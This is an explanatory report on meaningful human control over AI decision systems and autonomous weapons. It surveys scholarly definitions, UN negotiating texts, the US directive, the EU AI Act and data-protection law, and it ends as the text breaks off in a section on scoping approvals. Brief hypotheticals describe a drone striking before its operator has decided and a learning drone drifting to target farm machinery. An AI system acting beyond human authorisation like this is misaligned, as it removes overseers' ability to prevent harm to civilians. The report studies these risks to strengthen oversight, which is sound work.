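# Meaningful Human Control over AI Decisions: What a Supervisor Needs and How to Check It

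## What meaningful human control means

Meaningful human control means that a person understands what an automated system is about to do and can change the outcome. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have since applied it to medicine, self-driving cars, hiring and other fields where software helps make decisions about people. Its opposite is formal approval, in which a person signs off on the machine's output without examining it.

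*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) gives a minimal example of human involvement. A person sits in a room with instructions to press a button whenever a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires it without knowing what the target is, why the light came on or who is standing nearby. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses Herbert, a fictional personnel executive who turns down an applicant because the company's accredited hiring software recommended it. The software is biased against Black women. Herbert has the final say over hiring, but that authority doesn't help the applicant if nothing on the screen reveals the bias. Both supervisors can approve an action but don't know enough to tell when they should refuse, and the person with the light bulb also lacks permission to refuse.

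### The basic terms

In this report, the supervisor is the person whose job is to control an automated system's decision, whatever their rank or job title. A supervisor is in the loop when the system waits for approval before it acts, and on the loop when the system acts unless the supervisor intervenes. Many missile defences work on the loop. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with systems that defend against incoming missiles, rockets or planes in this way. Operators set the rules, switch the system on and watch it, but do not approve each shot. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, uses "off the loop" for systems that nobody can guide or override after release. These terms describe a person's position in the process but not what that person knows.

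A decision support system gathers or ranks information or makes recommendations, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Kozlovski's examples include COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, a Dutch system for detecting fraudulent child benefit claims, and Lavender and Maven, which recommend military targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Either type of system may flag a person or object when a score passes a set threshold. A false positive is a case the system flags wrongly. A supervisor overrides the system by rejecting or changing its recommendation.

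Overriding an AI system is harder than it sounds because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to miss what the machine does not flag. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bias is especially likely when the system works well. Someone who has watched a long run of correct recommendations can reasonably turn to other work, but is then not watching when a wrong one arrives.

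### How the phrase entered the weapons debate

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in its 2013 policy paper *Killer Robots*, in response to an ambiguity in British policy. A minister had told parliament that the operation of weapons systems "will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based solely on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 replied that someone always sets some parameters of a mission, so a promise of human control alone excludes almost nothing. The group asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, because a weapon might carry out several attacks in a row, each of which calls for fresh thought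 about the target and its surroundings.

In November 2013 the group took the idea to Geneva, to diplomats meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) told them that no state was likely to defend a weapon that roams at will and kills without reporting back. It added that a person who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is no safeguard either. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, turned these points into two premises:

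- A machine that applies force without any human control whatsoever is broadly unacceptable.
- A human who presses a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

The premises rule out the two ends of a range. Roff and Moyes deliberately left the middle open for negotiation, and nearly every question a practitioner has to settle falls there.

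### The lists of conditions

Several groups have tried to define meaningful human control. In 2013, Article 36 called for information, a positive human action to start the attack, and accountability. Its *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) added requirements for the technology itself and a capacity to intervene. Horowitz and Scharre based their account on how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use weapons. Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental body, starts from the psychology of human reasoning. Sterz and colleagues, a team from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, looked beyond weapons and asked what a person needs to reduce the risks an AI system creates.

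| Condition | Article 36, 2013 | Article 36, 2016 | Horowitz and Scharre | Sharkey | Sterz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Target area, why the object is a suggested target, mission aims, weapon effects | Outcome sought, technology, context of use | Enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Full awareness of the target area and of changes in it | Sufficient knowledge of the decision situation |
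| Judgment and time | Positive action to start the attack | Timely judgment and action | Informed, conscious decision | Active thought and sufficient time to deliberate | No separate item; time pressure weakens knowledge and power |
| Power to intervene | No separate item | Potential for timely intervention | No duty to recall a weapon after launch | Rapid suspension or abortion of the attack | Causal power over the system or its effects |
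| Training and technology | No separate item | Predictable, reliable, transparent technology | Tested weapon, trained operators | No separate item | No separate item; both support the other conditions |
| Accountability | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack | Commander and the wider system | Follows from informed decisions | No separate item | Follows from power, knowledge and self-control |
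| Supervisor's own state | No separate item | No separate item | No separate item | Active thought, as above | Self-control and fitting intentions |

Accounts of meaningful human control repeatedly call for information and a person's own judgment, but they disagree over how much information is enough. Sharkey demands full awareness of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre had already objected to an earlier ICRAC statement of that standard, arguing that since at least the catapult, people have fought without a perfect view of the target and with weapons they could not recall after launch. They would instead require the information a person needs to tell whether the attack is lawful. This standard is more usable for anyone who has to arrange control, because they can check whether each item on the screen helps a person make that judgment. But someone must first work out what the law requires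 for that particular decision.

There is less agreement about whether time and training are separate conditions. Sharkey counts time to deliberate as one, and only Horowitz and Scharre count training. Sterz and colleagues treat both as causes that affect their four conditions. Training can strengthen any of the four, while time pressure can deprive the supervisor of knowledge and, if the chance to override lasts a split second, of power too.

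Sharkey also ranks five levels of control, from a commander who deliberates with full awareness down to a weapon that selects and attacks targets alone. At the middle level, a computer proposes a target and a person approves it, which is what most people mean by a human in the loop. Sharkey rejects this arrangement because people who reason quickly and automatically accept suggestions, suppress doubt and ignore evidence they can't see. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf hunting his goats. Sharkey thinks a choice among several proposed targets could be acceptable if the operator has the time and attention to weigh each one.

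Sterz and colleagues examine the supervisor's own state most closely. They set four requirements: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power means that the supervisor can take some action that would avert the harm. A stop button that malfunctions, or an office that disregards objections by default, offers only what they call pseudo-options. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the decision situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about. Self-control is the ability to decide on any available course and follow it through. A supervisor can lose it through lack of sleep or in a job too dull for any normal person to stay attentive. Fitting intentions mean that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people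 of colour fails this requirement, but may fully meet the other three. The same is true of an official who lets a doubtful output stand because every override means filing a report.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if they meet all four requirements: power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. They add that the first three together make a person morally responsible. On that view, an organisation that withholds any of those three cannot fairly blame the supervisor for the result. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. This fits the account, but these are participants' own perceptions, and people can misjudge how much control they had.

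A supervisor's intentions also depend on the work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*) gave psychologists and computer scientists 82 machine-graded student answers to check in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often went through every answer in turn, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The researchers conclude that designers need to support supervisors' motivation as much as their understanding.

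Trabucco, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, doubts that Article 36's 2013 list picks out anything distinctive. Trabucco argues that the law of armed conflict already requires the information, that a compulsory human action sacrifices the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes too late to affect what the weapon does. Roff and Moyes, however, argue that people who expect to face consequences act differently beforehand. Trabucco proposes looking for control across the weapon's whole life. In the essay's fictional scenario, a drone requests permission to strike a vehicle that will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The drone fires while the operator is still deliberating, killing six noncombatants. Asking only whether the operator had control overlooks the designers and the planner who authorised such strikes in that area.

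### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a theory that covers the whole chain of people involved. They build on the work of the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people who act through machines and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

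Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A good record does not prove that it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A test of tracking is therefore counterfactual. It checks whether the system would have registered the difference if the facts had been different, and whether its behaviour would have changed if the responsible people's reasons had changed.

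Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take care of its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. This organisation fails the condition because no single person in it has both kinds of understanding.

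The sensor-fused artillery shell in Article 36's 2013 memorandum can serve as an example. A commander fires the shell over a chosen area, where its sensors search for the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first match. The commander cannot intervene after launch. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus may also match that signature.

The commander fires because the object is an enemy vehicle. If a school bus were there instead, that reason would be gone but the shell would still strike, so the shell by itself fails the tracking condition in the same way the classifier did. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the people as part of the system, and they allow the condition to be met by keeping hard cases out of the machine's surroundings. Suppose the commander has watched a small area and knows that it holds no civilian vehicles and that the shell will detonate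 or neutralise itself before any could arrive. The shell and commander together then meet the condition, because the commander would not have fired if a bus had been on the road. If the area is widened, or an hour passes between the last observation and the launch, tracking fails again even though the shell is unchanged.

The tracing test depends on who knows that the shell could hit a school bus. If the commander has learned that the sensors respond to any hot engine, military or civilian, and accepts having to answer for the passengers' deaths, the outcome traces to the commander. If the manual describes the shell only as detecting armoured vehicles, and the engineers who know better consider targeting the army's responsibility, the outcome traces to no one. The shell is then outside meaningful human control even when it hits a tank. An attack can pass both tests and still be wrong. A commander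 who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is culpable because they have control of it.

Wood thinks that tracking is too much to require of a machine. A thermostat set to 72 degrees Fahrenheit does not respond to the fact that a cold room would make a visiting colleague ill, yet its owner clearly controls it and has merely forgotten to use that control well. This objection is sound for the thermostat alone but weaker for the thermostat and owner together, which is the unit the theory applies to. The remaining disagreement is about negligence. Wood holds that a careless user has control and exercises it badly, whereas on the tracking account an arrangement that fails to respond to a relevant reason is to that extent out of control. An auditor has reason to prefer the stricter tracking account, because an audit is meant to find carelessness before anyone is hurt.

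Kozlovski's criticism, that the relevant reasons may not favour a single answer, is harder to answer. If one applicant has more experience and another more promise, and nothing makes either the correct choice, then telling the software to respond to the reasons does not settle which applicant it should recommend. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, add another difficulty. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system can track the reasons closest to the action perfectly but fail to track the more distant ones. Despite these difficulties, researchers have begun working on ways to measure the two conditions. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' own reports with records of their behaviour in partly automated cars.

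### Objections: vagueness and machine speed

Horowitz and Scharre warned early on that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" risked becoming "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that appears to solve the problem of autonomy without solving it. Part of the problem was that people borrowed the phrase carelessly. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, recorded in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Some then used the phrase to mean control over a weapon system, while others meant control over its critical functions.

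Article 36 argued in 2016 that the choice of adjective hardly matters. "Appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody states which elements of control are necessary, and "meaningful" is a placeholder for that statement. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", Wood reports, but somebody still has to say how much control is enough. Sterz and colleagues go further and defend the vagueness, because a factory robot and an admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. This is a fair defence of a general concept, but unless an organisation states the amount required for its own system, nobody can check whether its supervisors have it.

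The other objection is that no supervisor could meet the conditions. Schwarz (2018), in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, describes three limits. First, people who work with fast machines fall back on automatic reasoning and trust the output. Second, the machine cannot process anything that does not fit into data, and even its engineers may be unable to follow its calculations. The third limit is speed, since defensive guns such as Phalanx detect, evaluate and respond within seconds. Schwarz accepts meaningful human control as a basis for legislation but doubts that a person under these limits can still make a moral decision.

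Roff and Moyes had already accepted that "timely" intervention might mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that another system or process might intervene where a human is too slow. Because an automatic cut-out is not a human judgment, some person must have decided beforehand when it should trip. Wood bases the whole reply on such decisions. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, release it only at night, limit its range and running time, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. For Wood, a competent person who sets such limits controls the weapon even if nobody is watching when it strikes. On this view, a demand for direct human control over every attack is a "ban in disguise" and would also outlaw missile defences that have been in use for decades.

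Wood and Article 36 disagree less than that charge suggests. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, but it insists on limits in space and time because a commander's information goes out of date. It argues that in any given environment, a larger area and a longer operating time mean less control. Both therefore accept limits set in advance, but they disagree about how wide those limits can be before the judgment behind them no longer fits the situation.

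Limits set in advance address the problem of speed but do much less about misplaced trust, and on trust Wood comes close to agreeing with Schwarz. Wood distinguishes machines that extend a person's will from machines onto which a person offloads it, and thinks many decision support systems risk becoming the second kind. An officer who plans the release of an autonomous weapon has to think through the targets, the bystanders and what could go wrong. An analyst who sees the software's recommendation before forming a view, and trusts it above their own judgment, may personally approve every strike without controlling any of them. Wood grants that design and training affect which of these happens. Even so, a supervisor who takes part in every decision can have less control than one who set careful limits and then let the machine run.

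## What current rules require of the human supervisor

Weapons rules on human control mostly cover what people decide before the machine runs, such as its targets, area and running time. European and British rules on civilian decisions mostly cover the person who reviews a score or recommendation and can reject it. Neither specifies how much a supervisor must know about a case or how much time they need to judge it, so whoever arranges the control has to work that out.

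### The UN draft, measure by measure

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The nearest thing to an agreed international standard comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group's chair revised a common draft, the "rolling text", as states negotiated. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets that definition if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand.

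The draft prohibits using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through five measures, among others.

| Measure | What someone has to arrange | What the draft leaves undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible chain of command and control | A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and has due regard for ethics | Which person does this, when, and with what information |
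| Effects that the responsible people can anticipate and control | Limits on types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Any figure for how long, how wide or how many |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention | A barrier to such changes, including those that come from machine learning during the mission | What counts as significant, and whether intervention means approval or a chance to object |
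| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A stop command, a built-in mechanism or both | How fast is timely, and who holds the command |
| Defined perimeter and military objects only | A boundary and a restriction on targets | How sure anyone must be that an object is still military when the weapon strikes |

The limits on targets, duration, area and number are the most useful to a planner. For the sensor-fused shell discussed earlier, a commander would write down which vehicles it may strike, where and for how long it may search, and how many times it may fire. An auditor could then compare those limits with what the sensors can do. If the commander wrote "armoured vehicles" but the sensors respond to any hot engine, the written limit does not restrict the type of target.

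The rule on mission parameters matters most for weapons that learn in the field. Suppose a drone has orders to destroy artillery in one valley, and its software adjusts its image recognition after each pass. If the drone starts classifying farm machinery as artillery, its mission has changed, even though nobody has changed the assigned area or the target list. The draft would require a human to intervene only if that change is significant, but it provides no way to measure significance.

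The draft allows a weapon that nobody can recall, provided it destroys or disables itself. This is closer to the view of Horowitz and Scharre, who do not require recall after launch, than to that of Sharkey, who wants the supervisor to be able to abort an attack quickly.

States should also review each weapon's legality, and repeat the review after modifications that significantly change how it selects targets or what effects it has. They should test it in realistic simulations, train commanders and operators in its limits, give them understandable interfaces and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft sets no rate of missed errors at which mitigation counts as having failed, so a state could claim to have complied after giving a single lecture on automation bias.

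### What changed by September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that all 128 states parties had agreed on basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report's central phrase is now "control and human judgment", in which "human" modifies only "judgment".

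Delegates argued about that word order during the last week. In an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, Israel's delegate objects that "human judgment and control" could lead people to infer ongoing human control over the system's operation (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). In Israel's view, people may instead exercise judgment through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain backed the change because it regards human mechanisms as only part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the accompanying text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" linked to both "judgment" and "control".

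The change makes less difference than it may appear to, because the December measures already allowed people to exercise control through limits set in advance. At the same meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agreed that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Singapore's delegate objected to anything stricter because of the speed at which machines operate. One proposal would have required people to be able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was running, which Singapore considered impossible in air defence.

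Still, the old word order was useful to an auditor. The new one no longer suggests that a person is missing when a timer and a geographic boundary are the only controls after launch. A related passage let humans exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Bangladesh warned that indirect control could become merely remote or procedural.

A smaller edit may matter more to supervisors. The December text called on states to ensure that commanders and operators understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that understanding is difficult to ensure, according to that day's United Nations transcript. The revised draft therefore called on states to ensure that the capabilities, limitations and effects can be understood. A state could satisfy the revised wording, but not the December wording, with a good manual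 that nobody has read. A week later, the chair described the adopted report in the same terms as the revised draft, at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention.

The chair also dropped a draft paragraph restricting the manufacture, purchase and transfer of autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair thought "should" might weaken existing duties. The December text had required compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict). Human Rights Watch valued that wording because it also covers human rights law. The United States suggested narrower wording based on the convention's preamble, which refers to the international law applicable in armed conflict,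 and the chair adopted it.

According to another United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the definition hours before adoption. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its primary function. On that reading, a weapon with an approval step that someone can switch off is still an autonomous weapon. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as one enemy formation, from a class of targets within which the weapon selects targets itself. A weapon still meets the definition if personnel name only a class.

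States still disagree about whether the measures form a minimum. Canada does not consider them existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC argues that all of them are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary, because they specify no numbers and describe what armed forces already do. The ICRC's position is the better guide for designing a procedure. A tighter boundary, for instance, cannot make up for a missing time limit if civilians may enter the area an hour later.

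During the final week, the ICRC also asked the group to restore two details, the number of engagements and a restriction to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, whereas a school in which soldiers are sleeping is military only because of its use. If the soldiers leave before the weapon arrives, it will strike a school that is no longer a military target.

### Two more years, and no settled legal form

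The final report is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond the existing law of armed conflict and does not require constant direct control. Its delegate added that a weapon may still act autonomously within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Turkey also opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

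Russia and the United States likewise argue that existing law is enough, according to a March 2026 Reuters story carried by ThePrint. At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said human control was important for complying with the law but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. If states do that, an officer who arranges control has to meet only a national standard.

Austria wants to avoid this "myriad of national approaches". At the same meeting, it complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and it called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. The ICRC wants a binding instrument that goes further than the agreed elements. In its working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restricting their targets to objectives that are military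 by nature.

At the Review Conference, states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

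Løvold (2026) gives a fuller account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol. Over the final day and night, the proposal was weakened to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and then to one with prohibitions and restrictions but no settled legal force. Russia reportedly objected to those last terms and to the word "negotiate". By 3:30 on Saturday morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of the account rests on talk in the corridors. However, the Associated Press describes the same outcome.

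For now, commanders are accountable under the existing law of armed conflict and their own country's policy. They can best use the UN elements as a checklist.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" in the United States

The main American policy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the ...".

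American officials have explained in Geneva that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. "Judgment over the use of force" is also broader than control of the weapon, since a commander may exercise it just by deciding where and when to launch. An auditor therefore has very little to check from the phrase alone.

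The rest of the directive sets more concrete requirements. A weapon should complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it should end the engagement or request further input from the operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions and give trained operators an interface they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from that review, including supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. These requirements do not specify how much the operator must know about a particular target.

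Small Wars Journal (June 2026) described an update of the directive, due within 90 days, that might relax the requirement for human judgment for non-lethal or lower-risk autonomy. According to the journal, the requirement had long caused friction between fast procurement and legal review. Anyone relying on the 2023 text should check that it is still in force.

The directive and the UN elements both concern weapons, so they largely leave out decision support systems such as Lavender and Maven. The law of armed conflict still applies to attacks that rely on these systems. But Wood considers the analyst who approves a list of names most at risk of handing judgment to the machine, and rules written for autonomous weapons help that analyst least.

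### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and migration. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes. Two articles divide responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

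Article 14 governs the provider's design. The system must enable the supervisor, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

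Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Articles 14 and 26 address much of what went wrong for Herbert, the fictional personnel executive whose hiring software is biased against Black women. Under Article 14, the provider would have to let Herbert understand the software's relevant limitations, which surely include a known bias. Under Article 26, the employer could not give the job to someone with no power to depart from the ranking. However, Article 14 requires the provider to enable Herbert to notice and reject a bad recommendation, not to ensure that Herbert does. An employer could buy a well-designed system, train Herbert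 and then assign so many applicants that each gets ten seconds. "Necessary support" might be read to include time, but neither article mentions minutes or workload.

The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Having two checkers also does not guarantee independent judgments, since two people who see the same misleading image may make the same mistake.

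An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gives deployers more time to prepare than the original Act did. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

### When a score counts as the decision

Another European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

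Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

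In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked the agency how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

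The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The national court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The ruling prevents a situation where only the bank's refusal counts as a decision, even though only the agency knows the reasoning behind the score.

An organisation therefore has to look at what the supervisor adds to the score, and cannot rely on the supervisor's formal position at the end of the process. The court did not define "draws strongly", and no fixed rate of agreement with the score is enough to decide whether a case meets that description. A loan officer who follows the score in 98 of 100 cases may be following it blindly, or may have examined all 100 cases and found two errors. The organisation should be able to tell which from the case files, provided the officer has recorded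 what they considered besides the score.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

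Failing this test does not by itself make a decision unlawful. The Act permits many more fully automated decisions than the law it replaced, although it keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer that admits its hiring software decides alone may therefore have more duties to applicants than one that claims a manager reviews every case, which gives employers a reason to overstate the manager's role.

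The British regulator's guidance on AI and data protection offers a way to check such claims. Reviewers should actively check the system's recommendations rather than apply them routinely. They need real influence over the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the system. They should weigh and interpret its recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. These requirements come close to the power and knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require, but the guidance deals less with whether a tired or frightened reviewer will use them.

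### Green's objection: rules for a job people cannot do

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that rules like these can do harm. The 41 policies he examined take three approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot, and that training and explanations do not reliably help.

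The second half of the argument is that an agency can feel justified in adopting a faulty or contested algorithm because a person is nominally in charge. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who failed to intervene, so the oversight rule makes the system easier to defend without making it safer.

Green would shift the burden from the individual supervisor to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. A benefits office, for example, would have to test caseworkers on realistic files, including some with wrong scores, before the software affected any claimant. If the caseworkers missed the errors, the office would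 have to redesign the process or abandon the tool.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) agree in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often insert a person without considering whether that person can do the job. But besides catching errors, a person can explain a decision, treat the affected individual with dignity, take responsibility or slow a process down. A caseworker who misses statistical errors may still be the only one who hears that a claimant's income record belongs to someone else. They argue that lawmakers should therefore state which role they want the human to play and regulate for that role. This argument answers a blanket rejection of human involvement, but it does not justify a rule whose stated purpose is to catch the machine's mistakes.

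Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that supervisors may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes safeguards against both, including collective decisions, limited terms for overseers, and review of the overseers themselves. With these safeguards, human oversight need not depend on one attentive person. The safeguards also cost more, and overseers who share the same screen and workload may fail together.

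Green's objection is strongest against Article 14 of the AI Act, because an organisation can provide every required opportunity to intervene and still have supervisors who never notice an error. It is weaker against the SCHUFA ruling, because the court refused to treat a nominal human decision as decisive. Limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate do not depend on constant vigilance, but somebody must still choose them well and test that the weapon stays within them.

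This remedy is difficult to apply because armed forces cannot put every targeting system to a public vote, and an agency that wants a tool can commission a favourable test of its staff. But a military lawyer or an internal auditor with the right clearance can ask for the same results without making them public, and can refuse approval if nobody has measured whether the supervisors catch errors at the pace they will actually work.

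## Tying authority to a specific decision and its consequences

Before anyone can measure whether supervisors catch errors, their organisation has to write down what they are approving, what the approval will lead to, and who may refuse. A phrase such as "the commander approves the target" is too vague, because it could mean approving one lorry on one road, a list of 300 names, or a software setting that keeps producing names for a month.

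### What one approval covers

Under the law of armed conflict, commanders weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage. How much fighting counts as one attack is open to interpretation. *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a paper by the group Article 36, warns that human judgment over individual attacks may become "diluted to the point of being meaningless" if people interpret "an attack" more and more broadly. If an army calls a month of drone strikes one attack, a single approval covers hundreds of strikes that nobody considered separately.

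Suppose a brigade is searching a valley for rocket launchers mounted on lorries, using software that scores every vehicle in its drone footage. The brigade's commander could give approval in four ways.

The narrowest approval covers a single strike on a particular lorry. The commander can look at where the lorry is parked and what stands nearby, choose the weapon, and estimate who would die. They may still be wrong about the lorry, but the mistake affects only one strike, and they can learn from it before approving the next.

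If the commander approves a list of 60 lorries, they know how many strikes to expect but not what will be near each lorry when it is struck. A lorry in an empty field on Monday may be outside a clinic on Thursday. If 5% of the entries are wrong, three of the lorries are not launchers, and the commander does not know which ones they are.

For an autonomous weapon, the commander might instead approve parameters, such as any launcher in the valley between midnight and four, with at most six engagements. The scope limits in the UN draft are of this kind. The commander cannot foresee which vehicles the weapon will strike, but can foresee the worst case of six strikes in that area on objects that look like launchers to its sensors. The harm would depend on what else in the valley looks like a launcher, so the commander needs to understand both the weapon and the valley.

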